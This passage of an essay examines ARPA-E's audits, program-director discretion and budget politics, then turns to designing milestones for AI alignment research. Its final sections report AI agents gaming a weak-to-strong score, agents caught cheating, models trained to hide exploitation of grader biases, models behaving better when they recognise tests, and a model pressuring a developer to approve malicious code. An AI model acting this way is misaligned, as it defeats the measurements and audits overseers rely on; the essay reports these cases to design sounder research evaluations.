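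ARPA-E blamed the missed visits on pandemic travel restrictions and a 2019 government shutdown. It also said that some projects involved only software or computation, so visiting them was a low priority. This seems sensible, since there is little to inspect at a team that works entirely on computers. But the agency's policy called for visits at least twice a year and made no exception for such projects. ARPA-E has since updated the policy to specify when visits matter most, when a virtual meeting may be better, and how to document a visit. The new rules leave staff some discretion and make it easier to check how they use it.

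The same audit found that ARPA-E relied on what awardees reported about their inventions. Awardees that keep the rights to an invention must report on its use every year for at least ten years. The 20 awards produced 62 inventions. Reports were missing entirely for three of them and partly for another three, and ARPA-E hadn't checked the accuracy of the reports it did receive. Officials said not checking was normal across the government. ARPA-E agreed to do more, starting with a document on how it would interpret "validation". The auditors found no unreported inventions.

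Relying on awardees' reports can mislead a funder about research as well as manufacturing. Envia's early evidence that its record battery cells would last came from its own laboratories. An auditor could have checked whether ARPA-E had a copy of those results, but would have needed a battery expert to see why they weren't enough.

### Checking what awardees spend

Most of the auditors' findings about money concern ordinary bookkeeping and have little to do with discretion. In 2011, they questioned $280,387 in costs at two of the three awardees they visited. Most of it was overhead that a small company had charged at a rate no independent party had reviewed. The company had also charged for meetings with bankers, meals, and a fee to appear on local television. ARPA-E's contracting officer later decided that all but $1,701 of the $40,890 in questioned direct costs was allowable, mostly as technology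 transfer, but explained this to the auditors only orally.

The 2014 audit questioned roughly $547,000 at one company, which had to cover 20 percent of an $8.3 million project. Five of its senior staff had accepted below-market salaries, and the company counted the difference from market pay, plus related benefits and overhead, as $424,000 of its own contribution. Its accountant had discussed the idea with one of ARPA-E's support contractors and came to believe that the agency would allow it. The contractor never told the contracting officer, and ARPA-E then settled claims that clearly listed these charges. ARPA-E accepted all five of the audit's recommendations and began requiring written permission before an awardee changes how it pays its share.

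The same misunderstanding could easily happen with a milestone. Program directors and contractors often talk to teams, and a team could mistake a casual remark for permission. If a director says on a call that 330 watt-hours per kilogram would still be useful, the team may think its target has dropped from 350. A short email after the call would prevent this.

A third audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer* (2017), included one ARPA-E award. The awardee, SixPoint Materials, overcharged ARPA-E by about $42,000 out of $357,000 because it billed a fixed percentage of each employee's time instead of the hours on their timesheets. ARPA-E had discussed financial management with the company during award negotiations but didn't know about the overcharging. It agreed to give awardees more training and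 to resolve the questioned costs. Close technical supervision is unlikely to catch such errors, so a funder needs someone else to check the accounts.

In the three audits, auditors questioned roughly $870,000 of spending at four of the 12 ARPA-E awardees whose costs they examined. That is about what ARPA-E would spend on one extra year of a typical project. Auditors can therefore find every improper expense and still miss most of the money wasted through poor judgment.

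### Orders from above the agency

Senior officials at the department can also overrule ARPA-E's choices, and their reasons may be harder to trace than a program director's. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018) reports ARPA-E's account that in April 2017 the department's deputy chief of staff told the agency orally to stop all award negotiations. Four weeks later, a written memorandum announced a review of whether new funding matched the administration's priorities. Officials in the office that coordinated the review said they weren't aware of the oral order.

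The review team used five criteria, including whether the private sector was already funding the technology, but didn't score the calls. By late August it had approved $265 million, or 93 percent of the ARPA-E money it reviewed. One ARPA-E call was canceled on the team's recommendation. It would have funded lifelike three-dimensional images of people to help more people work remotely, and the team thought private companies were already paying for the technology.

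GAO interviewed 10 of the 68 teams affected. All 10 said they might have to extend their projects, and nine had delayed hiring. One company laid off two of its 15 staff, and another team missed two months of a three-month planting season. ARPA-E had asked three times what it could tell the teams, but never got permission to send them the message it had drafted. GAO made no recommendations. The department moved its next review to before calls were published, so that it wouldn't hold up teams that had already been selected. (GAO separately found that ARPA-E money had been withheld that year, which was unrelated to the review.)

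In 2011, auditors criticized an oral ruling on about $41,000 of expenses. In 2017, an oral order stopped every award negotiation at the agency, and the first approvals came six weeks later. A funder that asks program directors to explain their choices in writing should also ask this of the people who can overrule them.

The department's mass cancellations in 2025 raise this problem on a much larger scale. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *DOE OIG Response to CA Grant Terminations Letter* (2025) told members of Congress that the office would audit how the department cancels awards and whether it followed "established criteria". The cuts that prompted the audit request totaled $7.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s $7.6 Billion Energy Project Cuts Draw Federal Probe* (2025). Representative Zoe Lofgren was still demanding overdue answers about the terminations in October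 2026, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026). Such an audit works best if officials wrote down their criteria before they acted, because otherwise the auditors have little to compare the decisions with.

### Do written reasons limit discretion?

None of the seven audits mentions checking whether program directors recorded their reasons for passing over higher-scoring proposals. Reviewers would need those records to judge how directors used their discretion in selecting projects. A new director could use them to understand a predecessor's choices, and the agency could look for patterns, such as a director who keeps favoring one university.

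The main objection is that people choose differently when they expect an auditor to read their reasons. "This adds a second technology to the program" is easier to defend than "I think all three reviewers are wrong about this material", even though being able to act on the second kind of judgment may be the better reason to have a program director. Some directors might fund safer proposals, while others would fund the proposals they would have chosen anyway and write down a more respectable reason.

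Written reasons can also become meaningless. The 2017 audit found that the department's Office of Science had waived some final paperwork for 20 awards and had used the same standard wording for 19 of them, without addressing any award's circumstances. One company that had failed to submit final technical reports for three awards went on to win four more. A record like this takes staff time but doesn't show why they made a decision.

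Rules added after an audit can narrow discretion more directly. ARPA-E's request for investors' letters helps it avoid paying for work that others would fund, but it also adds paperwork for applicants and may disadvantage researchers who have never approached an investor. A rule that a project must end after two missed milestones would be easy to audit, but it would have stopped some projects that recovered. The revised site visit policy is a better model because it states the exceptions. We don't know whether the audits have made program directors more cautious, since Goldstein and Kearney's overall figure for promoted proposals combines the years before and after the first audits.

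Too little documentation also causes trouble. POGO, a watchdog group that had complained about DARPA's contracts, reports that the Defense Department's Inspector General found DARPA had often awarded them without proper evaluations or required approvals. An agency that skips these steps can't easily show that it thought an unusual choice through.

### The minimum record

A reasonable compromise is to require a specific reason for each important decision without listing which reasons are acceptable. Auditors would check that someone wrote the reason down at the time and that it fits the facts on file. Technical experts could later judge whether it was a good one.

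| Decision | What to record |
|---|---|
| Selecting projects | All scores and comments, any conflicts of interest, who recommended and approved each award, and why each promoted proposal won and each higher-scoring one lost |
| Changing a milestone | The old and new targets and dates, the evidence that prompted the change, and who agreed to it |
| Ending a project, or continuing after a missed go/no-go milestone | The result the team promised and the one it achieved, the alternatives considered, the team's response, and who decided |

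The record should include decisions to continue because a director who never ends anything would otherwise have nothing to explain.

Keeping this record needn't take long. If five of BEEST's nine winners were promoted over higher-scoring proposals, its director would have had to explain those five and the five they displaced. At half an hour each, those ten explanations would take five hours, compared with 37 hours for all 74 proposals.

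## Keeping political support when projects fail

President Trump proposed closing ARPA-E in every budget from fiscal 2018 to 2021. Congress instead increased the agency's funding each year.

### Proposals to abolish the agency

In a March 2017 budget outline, the White House proposed ending ARPA-E, arguing that private companies were better placed to pay for disruptive energy research. It also proposed ending the loan guarantee program that had backed Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011. The failure of particular ARPA-E projects played little part in the argument.

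Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress at the time, so opposition to the President's party can't explain why ARPA-E survived. The House's spending bill for 2018 would have ended the agency's funding, but the Senate's version kept it, and the final law raised its budget above the $306 million it received for 2017.

| Fiscal year | Trump's request | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Close the agency | $353 million |
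| 2019 | Close the agency | $366 million |
| 2020 | Close the agency | $425 million |
| 2021 | Close the agency | $427 million |
| 2026 | $200 million | $350 million |
| 2027 | $200 million | Undecided |

Under President Biden the budget kept growing, and the Department of Energy puts it at $460 million for both 2024 and 2025.

Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, may be a large part of why ARPA-E survived. He favored the agency, and he chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget during all four attempts to abolish ARPA-E. He retired in January 2021. It is hard to tell how many other members of Congress feel strongly about the agency, because they never vote on it alone. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), 82 senators voted for the bill that contains its 2026 budget, but that bill also funded the Justice Department and the national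 parks.

### The money withheld in 2017

In 2017 the Trump administration's Energy Department also withheld $91 million that Congress had already given ARPA-E, about 30 percent of the agency's budget for the year. The department did this because the President had proposed changes to that money in his 2018 budget, and it was acting as if Congress would agree.

GAO ruled in December 2017 that withholding the money had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers canceling it, but only after sending Congress a special message asking for the cancellation, and a proposal in the annual budget doesn't count as one. The department had released the money by the time GAO ruled, so the decision mattered mostly as a precedent.

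The delay could have done more damage if ARPA-E's project money expired at the end of the fiscal year, as many federal appropriations do. An official who opposes a program can sometimes kill it by waiting for its money to expire, but Congress lets ARPA-E keep its project money until the agency spends it. A private foundation can give a research program similar protection by transferring several years of funding at once.

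### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In his second term, Trump has asked Congress to shrink ARPA-E instead of closing it. *Mandate for Leadership*, the 2023 policy agenda from his allies at the Heritage Foundation that is better known as Project 2025, had called for eliminating the agency.

The request for 2026 was $200 million, which the department called a "fiscally responsible level" for high-risk research. The House proposed $350 million and the Senate $414 million, according to Holland & Knight. Congress settled on the House's figure, and Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The committee describes the result as $110 million, or 24 percent, below the year before.

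Congress gave ARPA-E 75 percent more than Trump had requested but still cut its budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* finds that Congress largely rejected proposals to eliminate programs at the Department of Energy that year, and that its deepest cuts to renewable energy and efficiency research were 31 percent for solar and 27 percent for wind. ARPA-E, which has supporters in both parties, lost nearly as large a share of its funding as solar and wind, the technologies Trump likes least.

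For 2027 the administration has again asked for about $200 million for ARPA-E, which is 43 percent below the 2026 budget, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The cut would save $150 million, and the department told Grist that it "demonstrates fiscal discipline". But the administration requested $957 million more than in 2026 in total for the agencies covered by the same bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), so the cut to ARPA-E seems to reflect priorities more than a shortage of money.

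Congress hasn't decided how much to give ARPA-E this fiscal year. The House bill contains $300 million for the agency, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own energy bill on November 12. Until the two chambers agree, the government is funded by a temporary measure that expires on December 11. It passed the House on September 1, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) describes another extension, into February or March, as the most likely outcome. Such extensions generally continue funding at existing levels. If the next one ran to the end of March, ARPA-E would have received about $175 million for the first half of the fiscal year, which is most of what Trump wants it to have for the whole year.

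Proposing to cut ARPA-E may weaken it more than proposing to abolish it. When Trump proposed closing the agency, Congress had to choose whether to keep it, and its budget rose by 40 percent in four years. Now that he is proposing a cut, Congress can compromise. It went about 40 percent of the way from the old budget to Trump's figure in 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would go a third of the way. If Congress kept compromising like this, ARPA-E's budget would be close to $200 million within a few years, without anyone having voted for that amount. But this pattern rests on one enacted budget and one bill, and Congress might have cut the agency anyway.

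### The case against ARPA-E

Opponents mainly argue that private investors would pay for the good projects, and that government officials shouldn't pick technologies because officials don't lose their own money when they are wrong and may favor whatever is politically popular.

The best direct evidence on private investors is still GAO's 2012 survey of applicants that narrowly missed an award. Few of them had raised venture capital or even tried to. Supporters more often cite the money investors put in after an award. Grist reports that, by the National Academies' latest count, ARPA-E's $4 billion has led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents.

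An opponent can reply that investors who put $20 billion into these technologies were evidently willing to pay for them without ARPA-E. Supporters have to show that the investors came because ARPA-E had paid for the early tests. According to Hiar, the National Academies write that the agency provides "valuable technical validation and derisking". This is plausible, but comparing awardees with rejected applicants can't prove it, because ARPA-E tries to pick the stronger applicants.

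The argument about private investors is much stronger for some technologies than for others. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries now attract plenty of private money, and the National Academies' 2026 review concluded that ARPA-E no longer needs to focus on them. It recommended harder problems, such as fusion, storing energy from summer for winter, and making steel and cement without carbon emissions. Steel and cement each produce around 8 percent of the world's emissions. Eliminating those emissions would greatly benefit the public, but a company could charge for that benefit only if governments put a price on carbon or customers volunteered to pay more. Chris Bataille, an energy researcher at Columbia University who wasn't involved in the review, told Grist that such projects get perhaps a hundredth of the money they need.

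A focused ARPA-E program funds competing ways to reach its target, as BEEST did with car batteries. This is a good answer to the charge that officials bet on one favorite technology, but a program director still has to decide that car batteries deserve $50 million and something else doesn't.

Trump's officials make such choices too. In its 2026 request, the department wrote that ARPA-E would focus on "reliable, firm power", meaning power available at any hour. Grist reports that the agency is still making new awards for fusion, critical minerals and long-duration storage. Adapting to the administration's priorities has probably helped ARPA-E survive, but a program director with a good idea for offshore wind, for example, may have to wait for a different president.

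### Why Solyndra drew more fire

Solyndra's bankruptcy is the best-known failure in federal energy funding, though ARPA-E never funded the company. In 2009, the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra to build a solar panel factory. When the company collapsed in 2011, taxpayers had to repay most of the loan. Congress held hearings, and politicians still cite the case. Many ARPA-E projects have failed since then, but most voters haven't heard of any of them.

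There are three common explanations, and nobody seems to have tested any of them properly.

The first is size. Solyndra's loan was worth more than 200 average ARPA-E awards, and more than Congress has ever given ARPA-E in one year. Envia is a rough comparison. The failure of its much-publicized record battery was embarrassing, but ARPA-E had paid the company only $4.0 million, and Congress didn't cut the agency's budget afterwards.

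Another explanation is that ARPA-E funds early research, where people expect failures and where ending a project doesn't put a thousand factory workers out of work. Congress's treatment of the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations fits both explanations, since that office funded large projects close to commercial use. According to Holland & Knight, it received $50 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026, and neither chamber had proposed any money for it. But Congress had created the office only in 2021, under Biden, and Republicans may have disliked it for that reason alone.

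The third explanation is that ARPA-E spreads its awards over many states, so many members of Congress have an awardee in their state or district. This probably helps a little, but a $2.4 million award creates few jobs, and a senator is unlikely to fight for the whole agency over a single award.

These explanations also leave out presidential politics. President Obama had visited Solyndra's factory in 2010 and praised the company as a model, and the company failed 14 months before an election. Even a $5 million award might have caused trouble if a president had promoted it on television. To separate these causes, a researcher could collect a few hundred failed federal awards and compare how often each came up in hearings and newspapers, after accounting for size, stage, location and links to well-known politicians.

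If size and stage do matter, expanding SCALEUP, as the 2026 review recommends, would leave ARPA-E more exposed to political backlash. SCALEUP helps earlier awardees get their technologies ready for the market, and expanding it may well be the right way to get technologies into use. But a failed SCALEUP project will look more like Solyndra than a failed project in an ordinary ARPA-E program does.

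### Natron Energy

Natron Energy was one such failure. ARPA-E supported the company's sodium-ion batteries for years, including with about $20 million through SCALEUP, roughly eight times the average award. Natron closed in 2025 after failing to find investors for its planned factory in North Carolina.

Grist blames Trump's reelection, which it says reduced investors' interest in electric vehicles. This can't be the whole explanation, because Natron sold its batteries mainly for data centers and industrial use. Competition probably mattered too. Lithium batteries had become much cheaper, which removed much of the reason to switch to sodium, and the Chinese manufacturer CATL launched its own sodium battery in April 2025.

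Natron had working batteries and customers, so the research had largely succeeded. The business failed at a stage that ARPA-E doesn't fund, and its closure therefore doesn't show that ARPA-E chose badly. The agency lost only what it had already spent. If the government had guaranteed a loan for the factory, Natron could have become another Solyndra. A funder that leaves the largest, late-stage investments to others can keep its own losses small, but it has to accept that some successful research will go unused.

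### Cancellation for political reasons

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it was canceling 321 awards worth about $7.56 billion. These cancellations had little in common with ARPA-E's practice of ending projects that miss their milestones. A program director recommends ending a project because of something the team did or found. The team knew the milestone in advance and could improve its chances by doing better work. Better work can't protect a team if officials cancel awards because of where the awardees are located.

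The department canceled 321 awards from six offices, including ARPA-E. It announced only a combined value of $7.56 billion, so ARPA-E's share of the money is unclear, but it was probably small. The average canceled award was worth almost $24 million, ten times the average at ARPA-E. Even if 50 of the canceled awards had been typical ARPA-E awards, they would have accounted for less than 2 percent of the total.

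The department gave reasons for the cancellations that could have come from a project review, saying that the projects weren't economically viable and didn't do enough for the country's energy needs. The City of Saint Paul and several nonprofits sued, and in January 2026 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that canceling their awards had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The government had conceded that a main factor in its choices was whether an awardee's state had voted for Trump in 2024. The ruling directly covered only the few awards at issue in the case.

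Political cancellations also make it harder to end projects for good reasons. A team that loses its award over a failed battery test may suspect that the real reason was its state's politics, and a program director may hesitate to recommend ending a weak project in a state that has already lost dozens of awards. A funder can reduce the suspicion by recording the missed milestone and the test result before anyone discusses termination. It should also count political cancellations separately from technical failures. Otherwise it will record sound projects as failures, and later researchers may avoid approaches that were never fairly tested.

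### Managing under the threat of cuts

ARPA-E's practice of committing a project's full cost in the first year matters most when Congress cuts its budget. Suppose the agency has $420 million a year for projects, as it did in 2025, and each project costs $2.4 million over three years. It starts 175 projects a year and has 350 older ones still running. Now suppose Congress cuts the project budget to $160 million, the amount Trump requested for 2026.

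| How the agency pays | Older projects it can continue | New projects it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost committed at the start | All 350 | 67 |
| One year at a time | 200 | None |

An agency that paid one year at a time would have to drop 150 projects regardless of their results. ARPA-E commits each project's full cost up front, so the cut falls on future applicants instead. This seems better, because a project that stops halfway has often spent its money on equipment and produced little, while a team that never started can apply elsewhere.

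Committing each project's full cost up front slows a new agency's start. With $420 million in its first year, the agency could begin 525 projects if it funded them one year at a time, but only 175 if it committed their full cost. Committing money early also protects projects only from Congress. In 2025, the department canceled awards that already had money committed to them.

A smaller agency also spends a larger share of its budget on management. The department's 2026 request would have cut ARPA-E's project money by 62 percent but kept $40 million for staff, contractors and other running costs, raising their share of the budget from 9 percent to 20 percent. Some of this is unavoidable, since program directors still have to supervise projects they started when the budget was larger. Critics can then call the agency inefficient, although the cut caused most of the change.

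### Publishing what failed

ARPA-E publicizes its successes, such as the 173 companies that grew out of its projects, but outsiders have a much harder time learning what happened to the rest of its 1,700 projects. The National Academies' 2026 review recommended that the agency do more to share lessons from projects that missed their milestones.

The most obvious benefit of publishing failed results is that other teams can avoid repeating a mistake. If one group spends $3 million learning that a coating cracks after 100 cycles and nobody publishes the result, a second group may spend another $3 million on the same coating. Final reports by awardees only partly solve this, because a company still looking for investors has a reason to describe a disappointing result favorably, as Envia did in its report to California. A company that has closed may have nobody left to write a report.

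A program director or one of the agency's contractors could instead write a page on each project, giving the original milestone, the result, the likely cause, and whether the approach is worth trying again. The cause matters most to other researchers, because a chemistry that can't exceed 330 watt-hours per kilogram is a reason to abandon an approach, while a company running out of money isn't.

Companies will object to some of this because a public account of a missed milestone could scare off investors while the team is fixing the problem, and it might reveal trade secrets. ARPA-E could wait to publish until a year or two after a program ends and let companies remove confidential details, as long as the result stays in.

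Publishing failures could also give the agency's opponents examples to use against it. Reporting every project in a program together would reduce this risk, because readers would see the successes alongside the failures. Before a program begins, the agency could also state the failure rate it expects. If it predicts that seven of ten teams will miss the target, and seven do, the result is easier to defend than seven failures that a journalist uncovers one at a time. The prediction would also show when a program had taken too little risk, for example if all ten teams met the target. There is no good evidence on whether this openness would gain or lose ARPA-E support in Congress.

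## Writing milestones for alignment research

Before a battery program starts, ARPA-E could predict that seven in ten teams will miss the target, because everyone involved would know what counts as a miss. A funder of alignment research usually can't make such a prediction, because it first has to decide what the teams should measure, and researchers have only partial answers to that question.

### What made energy milestones work

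Good energy milestones measure something directly relevant to the goal, as BEEST's battery cost target did. Outsiders can also repeat the tests, at least for weight and capacity. The threshold matters to buyers because the program director chose it with the cost of a gasoline car in mind.

Alignment researchers can often supply a repeatable test, because anyone with a copy of a model can give it the same questions. That is easier than building a second battery from fresh materials. Linking the results to the goal is harder. Researchers can count how often a model flatters its users or falls for a trick, but funders mostly want to know how it will behave in untested situations, including some with much higher stakes. Setting thresholds is harder still, since alignment has no benchmark like the price of a gasoline car.

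### Training methods and the performance gap

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using feedback that contains mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong generalization, using a weak model in place of the human trainer.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which builds on their work, describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and record its score. They then have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model (the student) on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done, which gives the ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is:

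PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right, the student gets 75 percent, and the ceiling is 90 percent. The student recovered 15 of the 30 points between its teacher and its ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

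A model with a high PGR can still be unreliable. At a PGR of 0.97, the student in this example would still get about 11 percent of questions wrong. PGR also becomes unstable when the teacher scores nearly as high as the ceiling. If the teacher scores 85 and the ceiling is 90, a one-point error in the student's score changes its PGR by 0.2. A milestone should therefore set a minimum gap between teacher and ceiling and require the team to report all three scores.

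In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR an explicit target for AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat questions and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total (perhaps seven times as long as the two people) and could submit unlimited attempts. Even so, a funder who had set a PGR of 0.5 as an 18-month milestone would have found that software could reach it in days.

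The agents' methods worked less consistently elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on coding. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but its half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

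PGR also has a more basic limit, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, which people won't have for the problems that motivate this research. PGR is therefore useful only if methods that let a small model teach a larger one also let people teach a system that knows more than they do. Nobody has worked out what PGR would be high enough.

Researchers can measure some failures more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to mitigate ten of them, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each failure had three to five public tests. The researchers scored a method on each test by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes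 a poor result on any one test more than an ordinary average does. If a method closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of three gaps, its ordinary average is 55 percent, but its geometric mean is only 32 percent.

A funder could copy several parts of this design. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further test for each failure from them. A separate check disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The top methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. Improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, in longer conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents optimized only one test for a failure, the improvement didn't generalize, which is a good reason never to base a milestone on a single benchmark.

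### Finding flaws that someone planted

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and auditors look for bad behavior that its developer may not know about. Neither group can easily prove that a method works on an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of the model's flaws. Planting a flaw solves this problem, because whoever planted it knows what the method should find.

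Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such a test, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. Other teams, who didn't know what the flaw was, looked for it with behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several found it, but the team without access to the training data failed. Outside auditors often lack that access, so a milestone should state exactly what the auditors may see.

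One model is too few for comparing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, built by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. An AI agent questions a model, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviors found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
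| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Interpretability tools helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only prompt the model. A tool could also reveal good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent, which might ignore or misread it. A milestone should therefore test whether auditors find more flaws with the tool than without it.

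How the flaw was planted mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The best tool found over 80 percent of the behaviors in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audits of 163 models with planted biases. Audits were more successful on models that stated their bias more readily (correlation 0.79). A team that plants its own flaws can therefore make its milestone easy without meaning to.

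The auditor's starting materials can also make a test too easy. Activation oracles are AI models that describe another model's internal activity in words. According to the newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found that these oracles do much worse when the auditor has no safe version of the model to start from. A developer may have kept earlier versions of its model but can't be sure they are safe. Fornasiere and colleagues tested a worst case, though, and an early version might still be good enough.

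AuditBench's scoring also leaves out false alarms. An auditor who lists the same ten common worries for every model will sometimes be right. A milestone should include some models without a planted flaw and count how often the auditor says they have one.

A funder can try to derive a threshold for audits, as Danielson did for batteries. Suppose a developer releases five models a year, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. The developer wants to keep the yearly chance of releasing a model with an undetected flaw below 1 in 1,000. Five releases carry roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one flaw, so the audit can miss no more than 1 flaw in 100. To show this with 95 percent confidence, auditors would have to find about 300 planted flaws without missing any. AuditBench's best tool missed 42 in every 100. The 2 percent is a guess and the weakest number in this calculation,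 whereas Danielson could look up the price of gasoline. Even 300 successes would cover only the kinds of flaws researchers thought to plant.

### What a theorist could promise

Nobody can schedule a proof, so a theory milestone has to accept more than one outcome.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) contains an example of a finished result. One of its lemmas concerns a simplified form of training in which the student's weights should turn toward a target direction. If θ is the target direction and w(t) is the student's weights after t steps, their overlap θ·w(t) equals 1 when both point the same way. The lemma applies if the steps are small enough and the weights already point roughly the right way. Then, with high probability,

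θ·w(t) ≥ θ·w(0) − c₁ε + tg

until the overlap comes within ε of 1. Here c₁ and ε are small constants, and g is a fixed gain per step that depends on the step size and the problem. Because tg grows with every step, the student has to keep improving. If the overlap starts at 0.80, c₁ is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and g is 0.0001, the overlap will reach 0.95 within about 1,550 steps.

A mathematician can check this proof without visiting a laboratory. But "alignment" in this lemma means the overlap of two vectors, and the model it describes is far simpler than real ones. A theory milestone should therefore list in advance the assumptions the team may use, including at least one that experimenters can test on a real model.

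A counterexample can be as useful as a proof. Suppose a team tries to prove that a training method always removes a hidden goal, but instead constructs a small network in which the goal survives. Other researchers then know not to rely on the method. A milestone could read: "By month 9, prove the claim for two-layer networks, or construct a two-layer network for which the claim fails." A team that can do neither could still prove the claim under a stronger assumption and explain why the proof needs it.

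Sharper definitions are harder to grade because a definition can't be true or false, but a funder can test whether one is useful. Before the work starts, outside researchers could write 30 short cases of model behavior, some of which might count as deception. After the team proposes its definition of deception, two groups that didn't help write it would use it to classify the cases separately. If the groups agree on 27 cases, and similar groups using the old definition agreed on only 20, the new definition is clearer, though it could still define the wrong thing.

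### Reasons to distrust a good score

A proxy measure tends to become less informative once people work hard to raise it, and AI agents work very hard at this. Wen and colleagues found that their agents raised PGR in ways that didn't involve learning from a weak teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and used the change in score to work out the correct labels. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

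Funders can make such tricks harder even without a perfect measure. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they caught agents cheating, although they may have missed other cases. More encouragingly, scores in the open-ended audits rose along with scores on the tests that the agents were optimizing. The test scores therefore tracked broader behavior, at least for ten familiar failures and in runs of up to 48 hours.

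In another experiment in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the early version's scores on the ten failures came close to the released model's. Perhaps these failures take little data to fix, or perhaps the scores miss much of what a developer's full alignment training achieves. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

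A team might also pass a safety test just by switching to a newer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose with both the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

The improvement can be real despite this correlation, since a model that knows more may well make fewer false claims. But a funder needs to know what its own money achieved. Comparing a model before and after the team's training, as Chen and colleagues did, removes most of the problem. However, their capability check rejects only methods that make a model less capable, so a method that worked by making the model generally smarter would pass. A funder could correct for this by subtracting the safety gain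 expected from the increase in capability. Suppose that, across existing models, 10 extra points of general capability come with 6 extra points on a safety test. If a project raises capability by 5 points and safety by 9, capability accounts for 3 of the 9, and the team can claim credit for the other 6.

Models increasingly recognize when researchers are testing them, and may behave better as a result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

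Researchers can correct for a model behaving well because it recognizes a test if they can estimate how often it recognizes one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests, recognizes 80 percent of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in 5 percent of the cases it takes to be real. This estimate will be too low if the model sometimes recognizes a test without giving any sign of it. Planted-flaw tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure the auditor's performance, and the people who planted the flaw already know it is there.

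Results may also fail to carry over to stronger models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were similar in size than when a model with 1.5 billion parameters taught one with 7 billion. The gap between people and a superhuman system could be far larger. Anthropic warns that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

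Battery researchers can check whether a result from a coin cell holds in a car battery by building the larger battery. Alignment researchers can't yet build the system they are worried about, but they can test whether their predictions hold for models of sizes that already exist. A team could measure how well its method works on models of three sizes and publish a prediction for a fourth, which outsiders would then test. Repeated correct predictions would make the next one more believable, although they couldn't rule out a sudden change at a larger size.

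### A four-year goal without agreed measures

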